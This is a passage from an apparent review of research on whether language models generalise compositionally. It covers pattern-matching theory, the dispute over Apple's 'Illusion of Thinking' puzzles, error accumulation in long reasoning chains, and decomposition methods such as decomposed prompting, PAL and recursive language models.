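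Small size alone doesn't explain the failures, since Llama 3 8B scored 8.5 per cent on new combinations and Qwen3 14B scored 0.01 per cent. Both models had learned far more varied tasks before the experiment, and fine-tuning on such narrow data may have overridden some of that learning. Another test randomly inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question. At a noise level of 5 per cent, Llama's accuracy fell from 100 to 32 per cent and Qwen's to 10 per cent. This result is harder to interpret because changing a letter can also change the right answer.

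Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the expected loss on test problems, R_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The theorem limits how badly a model can do when the test resembles the training data, but it does not imply that a model must do badly when they differ. If the distributions have nothing in common, the bound is at least 2B, which is more than any possible loss, so it holds for any model, including one that follows the procedure perfectly.

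### A definition that can be tested

"Pattern matching" can describe almost any use of past examples, so the sceptical conclusion that chains match patterns rather than follow a procedure is hard to test. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the term precisely. Suppose the inputs A B X and C D X both give 7 in the training data. This suggests that A B and C D are interchangeable. If A B Y gives 3, a learner can then guess that C D Y also gives 3, without knowing why.

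Under one definition of pattern matching, two fragments are functionally equivalent if they give the same result in at least k shared contexts in the data and conflicting results in none. The coverage of a dataset is everything a learner can reach from the training examples by swapping equivalent fragments. Pattern matching is generalisation within this coverage, so a model that succeeds outside the coverage must be using some other mechanism.

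To study matching alone, Chang and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on random lookup tables. In the basic task, one table turns the first two inputs into an intermediate value, and a second table turns that value and the third input into the answer. The models did no better than guessing outside the coverage, however long they trained. No learner could have done better, because the unseen entries of a random table can't be inferred from the seen ones.

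The results inside the coverage are more informative. With 50 possible symbols, 5,000 examples put every test question built from familiar table entries inside the coverage, if a single shared context counts as enough evidence. The models needed about 20,000 examples to answer such questions reliably, and they learned fastest where more contexts supported the swap. Chang and colleagues prove that the number of examples a matching learner needs grows roughly as n^c, where n is the number of symbols and

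c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

For k = 2 this gives an exponent of 2.25, close to the measured 2.26. At that rate, doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as many examples. The exponent changed little between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

Models needed less data when they wrote out the intermediate values. On three-step tasks the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols required about 3.4 times as many examples instead of 6. Chains helped less when one input affected the answer in two ways, as when a delivery charge depends on the destination through both distance and local tax. Two fragments are then interchangeable only if they share that input, so the model has to learn the swaps separately for each value of the input. Without chains, models failed to master such a task in normal training, even with most of the possible combinations in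 the data. Chains improved accuracy but did not make it perfect.

Chang and colleagues also describe two ways to generalise beyond the coverage. A learner can use a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or it can reuse one operation wherever it occurs in a problem. Reuse is close to what people mean by following a procedure. The experiments deliberately excluded it by giving each step its own random table. The results therefore show how far pattern matching can go, but not whether language models do anything else.

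### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple extended the sceptical case to reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disk can move at a time, and a disk can never rest on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
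- In Checker Jumping, two groups of counters in a line swap places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They handled moderately difficult puzzles better than versions without long traces, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Near that point, the models began to write shorter traces, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

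Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. This explanation again attributes the result to pattern matching, but they had no access to the training data to check it.

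Even some sceptics saw a problem with the inference. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus agreed with the paper's conclusions but acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He replied that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably. That is a fair complaint about the models' usefulness, but it doesn't show that they lack a procedure, since a person who makes a mistake on move 40 may still know the rule.

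Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a critical reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Claude Opus. He pointed out that the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles, which asked them to get six or more pairs across a river in a boat for three. He also noted that models sometimes stopped partway through the Tower of Hanoi and wrote that they did not want the answer to get too long.

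An earlier draft of the reply argued that output limits could explain the collapse. In the corrected version, Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, which leaves room for at least 12 disks, so the limits can't explain failures at eight or nine. He suggests that the models chose to stop early. He also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. This shows that they could state the procedure, but not that they could carry it out. As Shojaee and colleagues replied, such programs are probably in the training data.

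In a revised version, the Apple team removed the unsolvable puzzles and those with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, and that with eight disks the first wrong move usually came around move 40. They also checked whether random token sampling caused the failures. When DeepSeek-R1 always picked the most probable token, it failed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks.

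This deals with the objection about output length, but a model that knows the rule and sometimes slips could also go wrong at move 40. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) examined that explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle in which random labels replaced the usual order, so that a memorised solution would not help. As the number of moves grew, accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors add up. The fit doesn't prove that such errors cause the collapse, but it does mean that the shape of the collapse is not evidence against the models following a procedure.

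Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each size. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time from the current position, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule or making progress.

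Results on River Crossing changed greatly once every puzzle was solvable. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes nearly 200 crossings but little thought, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and these two moves can repeat until everyone is across. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few valid sequences of crossings. It had little difficulty with a boat for two, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs, so not all reasoning models share the failure they reported at that size.

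The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model. A simple repeating rule is also not enough to make a puzzle easy, since the Tower of Hanoi has one. The solver moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction, and makes the only other legal move in between.

Results also varied between models. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that most open-weight models managed three to five disks but failed completely at six or more. GPT-5 scored 71.7 per cent across the benchmark's hardest set of tasks. All these reruns used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show where the strongest models of late 2026 would fail.

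### Matching, procedures and new mathematics

Matching patterns and following a procedure probably differ only in degree. A model that matches whole problems has only memorised them, but one that matches single steps, and can use each step wherever it fits, behaves much like someone following a procedure. So it is more useful to ask how freely a model can recombine the steps it has learned than whether it "really" reasons.

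AI proofs in mathematics are strong evidence against the sceptical view that models can only adapt solutions close to ones they have seen. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and proof-checking programs had confirmed some of the results. Nobody had a complete proof of these theorems, so a model could not have copied one from its training data. It may have known every technique in the proof, but it had to combine them in a new way and get every step right.

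These proofs are weaker evidence about reliability, because one successful proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, or whether the same system would solve other problems that need the same techniques. They are therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' view that current models are still unreliable at compositional generalisation. They are also compatible with the sceptics' second premise, which is about how accuracy changes across many problems, since a model can find a remarkable proof and still make a mistake on move 40 of a simple puzzle.

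A proof also doesn't show how much a single chain of thought contributed. If a system makes many attempts and a program rejects the faulty ones, the result can be correct even when most of the chains are not. And the proof of a new theorem can closely follow the structure of a known proof, which would make the new combination a fairly small step. To measure that step, researchers would need to withhold a specific combination of techniques from training, then count how often the model finds it across many theorems and how many attempts it needs.

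## When longer chains lower accuracy

A model that has learned every step of a procedure can still fail on most long problems. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing every step correctly is about 60 per cent over 50 steps and about 13 per cent over 200.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that a single mistake ruins the answer. Under the same assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps, H, a model can complete with probability s when each step succeeds with probability p:

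H ≈ ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising that accuracy to 99.9 per cent extends the chain to 693 steps. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models, although the second can handle problems ten times as long.

The result changes a good deal if the assumptions fail. A model that corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1 per cent, so it completes 200 steps about 82 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent. Errors may also cluster on certain problems. If a model makes no errors on half the problems and errs on 2 per cent of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1 per cent, but it completes 200 steps on about 51 per cent of problems. If the error rate rises along the chain, the model completes 200 steps less often.

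### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues measured how the error rate changes from turn to turn on a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, without writing intermediate steps. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

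Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried over can't explain the drop.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that turn when the history had no errors, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy. Greater size therefore seems to help models handle long text but not earlier mistakes in it. The researchers suggest that errors lower accuracy because models are trained to predict likely text, and a history full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

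Qwen3 models that wrote a trace before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. But the history did not include their earlier traces, and the new traces did not refer to earlier answers, so the models may have worked out each turn afresh. This result doesn't show that mistakes within a trace are harmless, and Feng and colleagues' editing experiment suggests that a failed attempt can keep affecting later steps in the same trace.

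Writing a trace also let models complete far more steps in a single reply. The researchers measured the longest list of words, given all at once, that a model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 handled at most six words when it answered directly, while its reasoning version, R1, handled over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it repaired none of them, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

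So a long trace does not inevitably fail after a few dozen steps. A sum is an easy case, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order and in separate groups. Many other tasks must be done as one long sequence of steps.

### A claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that the design of transformers sets a much lower limit on tasks that require exact tracking. In its main task, a model rearranges a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours, and writes out the list after each swap. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across twelve models from 2024 and 2025, accuracy fell below 50 per cent at depths ranging from 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 31 for o3-mini.

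The results fit an error rate that rises along the chain. For GPT-4o, it starts at 2 per cent and increases by a tenth of a percentage point with each step. The probability of completing d steps without a mistake is then at most

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

The predicted accuracy falls to a half at about 22 steps, compared with about 34 if the error rate had stayed at 2 per cent. At depth 30 the formula gives 35 per cent and GPT-4o scored 34 per cent, but Guo and colleagues had fitted the formula to the same results. They also found that an error was 2.87 times as likely after another error as after a correct step. Some of that difference may only reflect position, because late steps are less reliable anyway and tend to follow errors more often.

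Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention, which spreads more thinly as the text grows, and argue that training can't overcome this. Their main evidence is that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 shortest solutions raised accuracy by 6.2 points at depths of up to 10 but by only 0.9 points beyond depth 20. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by only about a point.

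This evidence is too weak to show that the architecture sets a ceiling. The fine-tuning result comes from one small model that learned by imitation, so it is weak evidence about larger models, more data or reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish a ceiling either. With rough figures for GPT-4o, it allows a single layer to read about 18,000 bits, while identifying one arrangement of 16 items takes about 44. They acknowledge that total capacity does not limit the models and that they have not derived the rising error rate from the theorem.

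The task's format makes a hard limit at this depth even less plausible. The model writes out the whole list after each swap, so it needs only the latest list and the target to choose the next swap. The theorems on written steps show that suitable transformers can track such changes indefinitely, and small transformers trained to do so have handled 128 rearrangements of five objects without a mistake. Those transformers had fewer objects to track and did not have to choose the moves, but their chains were several times longer than the supposed limit.

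How the limit depends on a model's design is also unclear. Guo and colleagues fitted it to the square root of the network's width using four open-weight models, but a formula based on the number of parameters fits at least as well. A thesis with the same title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives the same range of depths but uses a formula based on both width and number of layers. The experiments also capped visible output at 8,192 tokens and ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort, so these two models might have reached greater depths with more tokens or higher effort.

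On problems deeper than 20, the models solved 17 to 42 per cent unaided and 76 to 94 per cent with a tool. The tool was an exact solver that returned the complete sequence of swaps, so the model only had to call it and report the result. The comparison shows how much a perfect solver can help, but not why the models failed without one.

### Deep tasks and broad tasks

Tong and colleagues found that on some deep tasks, a model does worse when it writes out a proof than when it answers directly. Their dataset has over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if … then". Each comes with a proof of whether it is true or false, written in a language a computer can check.

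They define a statement's depth as the number of distinct states its proof passes through, including any dead ends before it backtracks. The breadth of a family of statements is the number of different statements of a given size. Size is the number of propositional symbols, and statements that differ only in variable names count as one. "If p then q" and "if q then p" are therefore the same statement, but "if p then p" is different.

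The dataset has four families of problems. Two are broad and mostly shallow. One of these contains every kind of statement, and the other contains only statements built from "if … then". The remaining two families are narrower and deeper. In one, the model in effect has to check whether a proposition appears in a list joined by "or". The other, the deepest of the four, contains versions of the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. Proofs of these versions can be exponentially long.

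The models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length for their family, then tested on statements with longer proofs. Writing a proof before the verdict usually improved accuracy on the two broad families, especially for larger models. Answering directly was usually more accurate on the two narrow families, with the largest gap, 50 points, on the pigeonhole statements. Qwen, Gemma and Llama models all showed this pattern.

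Models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts than models that answered directly, though this may be partly because many of their proofs of deep statements never ended. An unfinished proof counted as a failure, though a guess between true and false would often have been right. Even when the verdict was correct, the proof was not always valid.

Since the narrow families were also the deeper ones, these results can't separate the effects of depth and breadth. Tong and colleagues therefore studied a simpler task in which they could vary the two independently. The task has B separate lines (its breadth) of D symbols each (its depth), and each symbol leads to the next in its line. The model has to decide whether one symbol leads to another, directly or through other symbols. It is trained on pairs that are close together and tested on pairs that are further apart.

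The models are transformers with a single layer of width H. One version answers directly, while the other first lists the symbols in the second symbol's line as its reasoning trace. The table shows how their performance changes with task size and network size.

| | Direct answer | Trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on distant pairs as breadth grows | Falls in proportion to 1/B² | Stays level |
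| Greatest depth a network can learn | Proportional to H | Proportional to √H |
| Greatest breadth a network can learn | Proportional to H² | Proportional to H² |

The trace helps with breadth because it lists the whole line however far apart the two symbols are, so a distant pair looks much like the pairs in training. The direct version relies more on patterns tied to particular lines, and these can fail at new distances.

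Greater depth favours direct answers because it lengthens the trace. The trained networks spread their attention almost evenly over all the symbols, so the symbol that determines the answer has less influence as the list grows. Doubling the depth requires twice the width in a direct network and four times the width in a network with a trace.

This theory assumes that the trace is complete and correct, so it can't explain proofs that never end. In a summary published in November 2026, Tong and colleagues attribute the harm from long traces to this dilution of information. In their paper, they are more cautious and point to unfinished proofs as an important cause in the language models.

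Tong and colleagues also caution that training on supplied proofs does not fully model reinforcement learning, which should at least discourage traces that never end, because they earn no reward.

### Reasoning about irrelevant details

Extended reasoning can also lower accuracy on problems that need hardly any steps. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that begin with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", continue with irrelevant Python code or statements about probabilities, and end by asking how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always 2.

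Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without extended reasoning. When the researchers asked it to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with the numerical distractions and to about 80 per cent with the code. Models' reasoning traces often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant details. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to rely on plausible but misleading information, though adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

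In a second set-up, Gema and colleagues let the models decide how much to write, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five numerical distractions, DeepSeek-R1's shortest responses were right about 70 per cent of the time and its longest about 30 per cent. This is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a confused model may write more. R1's accuracy did not fall in this way when the researchers requested longer reasoning. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did better when asked to reason for longer, but when they chose the length themselves, their longer responses were less accurate.

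*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same ranking method on other benchmarks. When the prompt contained distracting material, longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark. Without it, they were more accurate on some and less accurate on others. Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic sets such as GSM8K. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on what else is in the prompt.

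### Joining tasks that a model can already solve

A long trace can also contain too little reasoning about each part of a problem. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put several unrelated questions into one prompt. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts. They then retested the model on single questions in fresh runs, so that lucky answers during selection would not exaggerate the drop in accuracy from combining questions.

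Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 points when one prompt contained ten questions from GPQA. Across models, the losses were larger than error rates on single questions would predict. Another test, which did not use the first test's method of selecting questions, put GPQA questions in random groups of six. Accuracy fell from 49.1 to 23.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but only from 89.5 to 88.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

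The models ran well short of their context limits in most cases, but they wrote less about each question. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a question in a group of k, then roughly

T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m

The median value of m was −0.54, so a question in a group of ten received about 29 per cent of the tokens it would have alone. Long and short traces shrank by about the same proportion. Questions that needed little reasoning still had more than enough tokens, and most of the new errors were on questions that needed long traces. Each model tended to fail on the same questions across group sizes, but different models mostly failed on different questions.

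Forcing a model to stop reasoning early produced a similar pattern of errors, which supports this explanation. Li and colleagues do not know why models shorten their reasoning when questions share a prompt. Reinforcement learning did not stop OLMo 3 7B from shortening its reasoning, but it reduced how much accuracy the model lost for a given amount of shortening.

Models also reason more than they need to on many single questions. Li and colleagues first measured how grouping affected the answers to each question. They then put robust questions into large groups and fragile ones into small groups, which cut the number of tokens by 43 per cent on average without lowering accuracy. Replacing the measurements with a predictor based only on each question's wording saved fewer tokens.

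No question in these groups depends on the answer to another, so answering them all requires no compositional generalisation. The results still matter for experiments that test skills separately and then together. If a model does worse on the combined task, it may have failed to combine the skills, or it may have reasoned too little about one of them. Comparing how many tokens it uses for each skill when the skills are tested separately and together would help distinguish these explanations.

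## Giving subproblems to separate model calls and to code

When several questions share a prompt, models reason less about each one. A harness can avoid this by giving each question its own call. Separate calls may also help with compositional generalisation. If each call contains only a short subproblem of a familiar kind, every part of a task can be in distribution even when the task as a whole is new. Zhang and colleagues call such a task locally in distribution.

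Something still has to split the task and combine the results. People mostly designed these steps in advance in the earliest systems, while in later ones the model writes a program that does them.

### Separate prompts for separate skills

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each skill its own prompt, called a handler. Another prompt, the decomposer, has the model choose the next subproblem and name a handler for it. A program then passes the subproblem to that handler and returns the result. Least-to-most prompting also uses separate calls, but it uses one prompt to solve all the subproblems.

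One task was to join the letters at a given position in several words. The fourth letters of "Herbert Alexander Simon", for example, are b, x and o. GPT-3 was bad at finding a letter by its position, so Khot and colleagues split that skill between two handlers, one that lists the letters with their positions and another that looks up the letter at the required position. The exemplars had three words, but the method stayed close to 100 per cent accurate on four and five words, while chains of thought became less accurate.

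As a control, they wrote out the same steps in a single chain-of-thought prompt. This did worse, so the steps alone don't explain the result. But separate prompts also leave room for more examples of each skill, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shorter context helped.

The decomposer can also call itself. To reverse a list, the model splits it in half, reverses each half and joins them in the opposite order. It keeps splitting until the pieces are short enough to reverse reliably. Recursion helped a weak version of GPT-3 reverse lists longer than the examples in its prompt. Writing out the whole recursion as one chain did not work.

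Khot and colleagues also tested new combinations of relations directly, with questions about invented films, people and awards. Chain-of-thought prompting lost accuracy on the new combinations, while decomposed prompting gained slightly, apparently because the new questions used easier relations. As with SCAN, people had written the examples that showed the model how to split a question.

### Running the steps as code

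A handler can also be an ordinary program. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write its solution in Python and let an interpreter run it. If Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, the model writes lines that store these numbers, multiply 5 by 3 and subtract the result from 23. Python then computes that she has 8 dollars left. The model has to work out the steps itself, which it doesn't have to do with the ready-made solver in *The Deterministic Horizon*.

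The same version of GPT-3 solved 65.6 per cent of GSM8K problems with chains and 72.0 per cent with programs. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, the figures fell to 23.1 per cent with chains and 61.2 per cent with programs. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the chain's reasoning was almost the same with large numbers as with small ones, so most of the errors came from the arithmetic. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports an average gain of around 12 per cent from a similar method.

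Some steps need the model's judgement as well as code. One problem lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The model writes a table containing only the vegetables, and Python adds up the quantities to get 7. On such problems, the model scored 96.7 per cent when it wrote programs and 73.0 per cent when it wrote chains of thought. But with 1,000 items, the model would have to read the whole list and write out every judgement itself.

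### Programs that call the model

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, removed that limit by letting the program call the model. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model, called the root, starts with only a short description of the input, such as its length. It writes code to inspect the input, and the harness shows it a shortened version of the output. Its code can also call the model on pieces of the input, in a loop if necessary, and keep the replies in variables.

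Suppose the input is 1,000 short messages and the question is how many are complaints.

1. The root writes code that prints the first few messages, which shows that there is one message per line.
2. It writes a loop that cuts the list into 50 batches of 20. For each batch, the program calls the model with those 20 messages and an instruction to label each one "complaint", "question" or "other".
3. The program stores the 50 replies, checks that they contain 1,000 labels and counts the complaints.
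4. The root prints the count, checks that it is plausible and submits it.

The root never reads most of the messages, and no call labels more than 20. With 8,000 messages, the same program would make 400 calls.

Zhang and colleagues print two runs from their 2026 experiments that follow this pattern. In training, the model labelled 787 questions in batches of 20, using 41 calls. In the test, it labelled 6,374 questions in batches of the same size, using 321 calls. Six labels in the test run were "country", which was not an allowed category, and the root's code counted them as "location".

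The count can be nearly right even when many labels are wrong, because the errors can cancel. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 messages are complaints, the model labels 84 per cent of each kind correctly, and its mistakes are split equally between the two wrong labels. It would label 252 real complaints and 56 other messages as complaints, for a total of 308. About 160 labels are wrong, but the count is off by only 8. The errors would not cancel if the model often mistook questions for complaints but rarely did the reverse.

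### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn such programs on short tasks and reuse them on longer ones. They trained Qwen3 30B with reinforcement learning in four set-ups. The plain model read the whole input in its prompt. In Pi, a harness for coding agents, the model could search the input with shell commands and delegate work to helper agents, but had to write out each request. The other two set-ups gave the model a Python session. Programs could call the model in the recursive language model (RLM) set-up, but not in the code-only harness.

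The table shows scores out of 100 after training on a mixture of six short tasks, with the RLM's score before training for comparison. The first six tests are longer versions of the training tasks, and the last three have a similar structure but a different subject.

| Test | Length relative to training | Plain | Pi | Code only | RLM, untrained | RLM, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (reproduce a chosen passage) | 64× | 1 | 33 | 56 | 2 | 88 |
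| GraphWalks (follow links in a network) | 2–8× | 8 | 12 | 84 | 30 | 98 |
| LongBench-Pro (varied document tasks) | 8× | 37 | 20 | 28 | 26 | 40 |
| OOLONG (label and count questions) | 8× | 32 | 20 | 0 | 32 | 60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (list pairs of users by label) | 4× | 28 | 1 | 34 | 18 | 75 |
| Ada-LEval (pick the best answer) | 16× | 36 | 10 | 32 | 24 | 46 |
| OOLONG with spam messages | New subject | 36 | 46 | 4 | 36 | 56 |
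| OBLIQ (find analogous mathematics) | New subject | 23 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| OBLIQ (find errors in chatbot transcripts) | New subject | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 19 |

The trained RLM did best on all nine tests. Each test has only 20 to 115 problems, and the scores come from the best point in each training run, so a lead like 40 to 37 means little. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on one subject at a time and tested them on another, and the RLM transferred best. In one pair of runs, the root ranked tweets and then chatbot conversations with almost the same program, changing only the instructions inside the calls.

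Code alone was enough for much of GraphWalks, because a short program can follow links exactly in a list of any length. It failed on OOLONG, where the answer depends on what each question means. The code-only harness also trailed the RLM on MRCRv2, but model calls probably don't explain that gap, since the RLM made them on at most 2 per cent of MRCRv2 problems in a separate experiment. The code-only harness may have done worse because it let the model print unlimited text into its own context.

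The 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues also found that separate model calls help only on some tasks. With GPT-5 as the root, the calls raised the score on OOLONG from 36 to 56. On questions about large code repositories, Qwen3-Coder scored 66 without calls and 56 with them. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) focuses on choosing among several candidate programs, which need not call the model.

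### Whether the subproblems stay familiar

Zhang and colleagues support their account with a bound. If rewards range from 0 to 1, then

test reward ≥ 1 − e − h − l

where e is how far the average training reward falls short of 1. The term h measures how much the root's choice of programs differs between training and test tasks, and l how much the reward for running the same programs differs. A model that averages 0.95 in training, with h = 0.05 and l = 0.1, must average at least 0.8 in the test. Writing the right program is therefore not enough if the calls inside it become less reliable.

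The researchers checked the calls directly for most of the tasks where the correct answers to subproblems were known. The trained model labelled 85.6 per cent of OOLONG questions correctly on training tasks and 83.7 per cent on the longer ones. It labelled spam messages about equally well. Its accuracy at judging candidate answers in Ada-LEval fell more, from 93.4 to 83.0 per cent. In OBLIQ, where guessing would give 50 per cent, the model scored a relevant text above an irrelevant one 79.3 per cent of the time when it judged writing style, but only 67.3 per cent when it judged mathematics.

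Zhang and colleagues treat a subproblem as familiar if the model solves it reliably, without checking whether similar ones appeared in its training data. Their explanation is therefore partly circular, because they count the model's success on subproblems as evidence that those subproblems were familiar.

One of Pi's failures shows why the answers to subproblems need checking. In training, it used a helper to count two kinds of question, got 12 and 1, and correctly answered that the first kind was more common. On a file eight times longer, it made the same calls, got 12 and 1 again, and gave the same answer, which was now wrong. The counts were meaningless both times, but the first run had earned full reward because its final answer happened to be right.

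### RLM-27B

Training on the short tasks helped less on harder benchmarks with a different structure. It raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8 27B, used as an RLM, from 46.1 to 48.5 on eight such benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built artificial training tasks for each benchmark. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate data from the benchmark and asked it to find a program to solve the task. Claude then created new problems that the same program would solve. In some of these, the calls returned prepared answers, which reduced the compute needed for training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8 27B on about 9,500 successful traces, mostly of the root's work, to produce RLM-27B.

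RLM-27B averaged 58.5 on the eight benchmarks, a reported gain of 12.4 points, or 26.9 per cent, over the untrained model in the same harness. The plain model averaged 30.5. RLM-27B also used about half as many tokens per problem as the untrained RLM.

The gains were larger on benchmarks whose questions shared wording with the artificial task descriptions. On five benchmarks, many or all of the test questions shared a sequence of 13 words with those descriptions, and the gains ranged from 9.9 to 30.6 points. On the other three, no question did, and the gains were 4.8, 1.7 and 0.1 points. The documents were different, so RLM-27B had not memorised the answers, but it seems to have gained most on types of question it had practised. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the wording may not be the cause.

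### What a separate context adds

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, isolated the effect of hiding text from the model by training two versions to predict the same steps. One version could see everything written so far, and the other could see only the current subproblem. Given enough data, they did about equally well in distribution. On traces only modestly longer than those in training, the version that saw everything failed badly, while the other stayed accurate.

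Yang and colleagues argue that extra text offers shortcuts. For example, an earlier result might happen to equal the final answer in every training problem. A model that can see that result can learn to copy it, and will go wrong when the two differ. They prove that a transformer with a few extra layers could ignore the irrelevant text and apply the intended rule. Hiding the text therefore matters because it affects which rule the model learns.

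A separate context also helped RLM-27B with chains of four unrelated tasks, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. It solved 97.5 per cent of these tasks individually, so it would complete about 90 per cent of chains if joining the tasks made them no harder. When the root worked through all four tasks in one trace, it completed 55.2 per cent of chains. After further training to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5 per cent. When it was only prompted to hand them over, it completed 47.2 per cent, fewer than in one trace.

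### Whether the network or the program does the composing

A sceptic could say that the network is not generalising compositionally here. Python runs the loop, stores the intermediate results and adds up the counts, while the network only labels short texts, which it could already do.

The reply is that the network learned to write the program. Training raised the RLM's score on OOLONG from 32 to 60 with the same harness, so the harness can't explain the gain. The prompt advised the root model to plan a decomposition and delegate the work, but when Zhang and colleagues removed that advice, the results were similar except on MRCRv2.

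That reply is sound, but the root's successful test runs closely resembled runs from training, as the method intends. They show that the network had learned a reusable program and when to apply it, but not that it could combine parts of two programs into a third. The evidence is weaker still for RLM-27B, because another model had devised the programs.

A single label-and-count program written by a person would be a useful baseline for separating the two contributions. If it matched the trained model on every OOLONG test, the network's contribution would be the labels and the choice of a known program. A stronger test would withhold a program structure from training. Researchers could train a model to filter and count documents, and separately to score and rank them, then give it a task that requires filtering before ranking. If it wrote a working program without a hint, the network would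 have composed a new structure. Researchers could also remove the interpreter and have the network carry out its own program in writing.

### Costs and tasks that don't split cleanly

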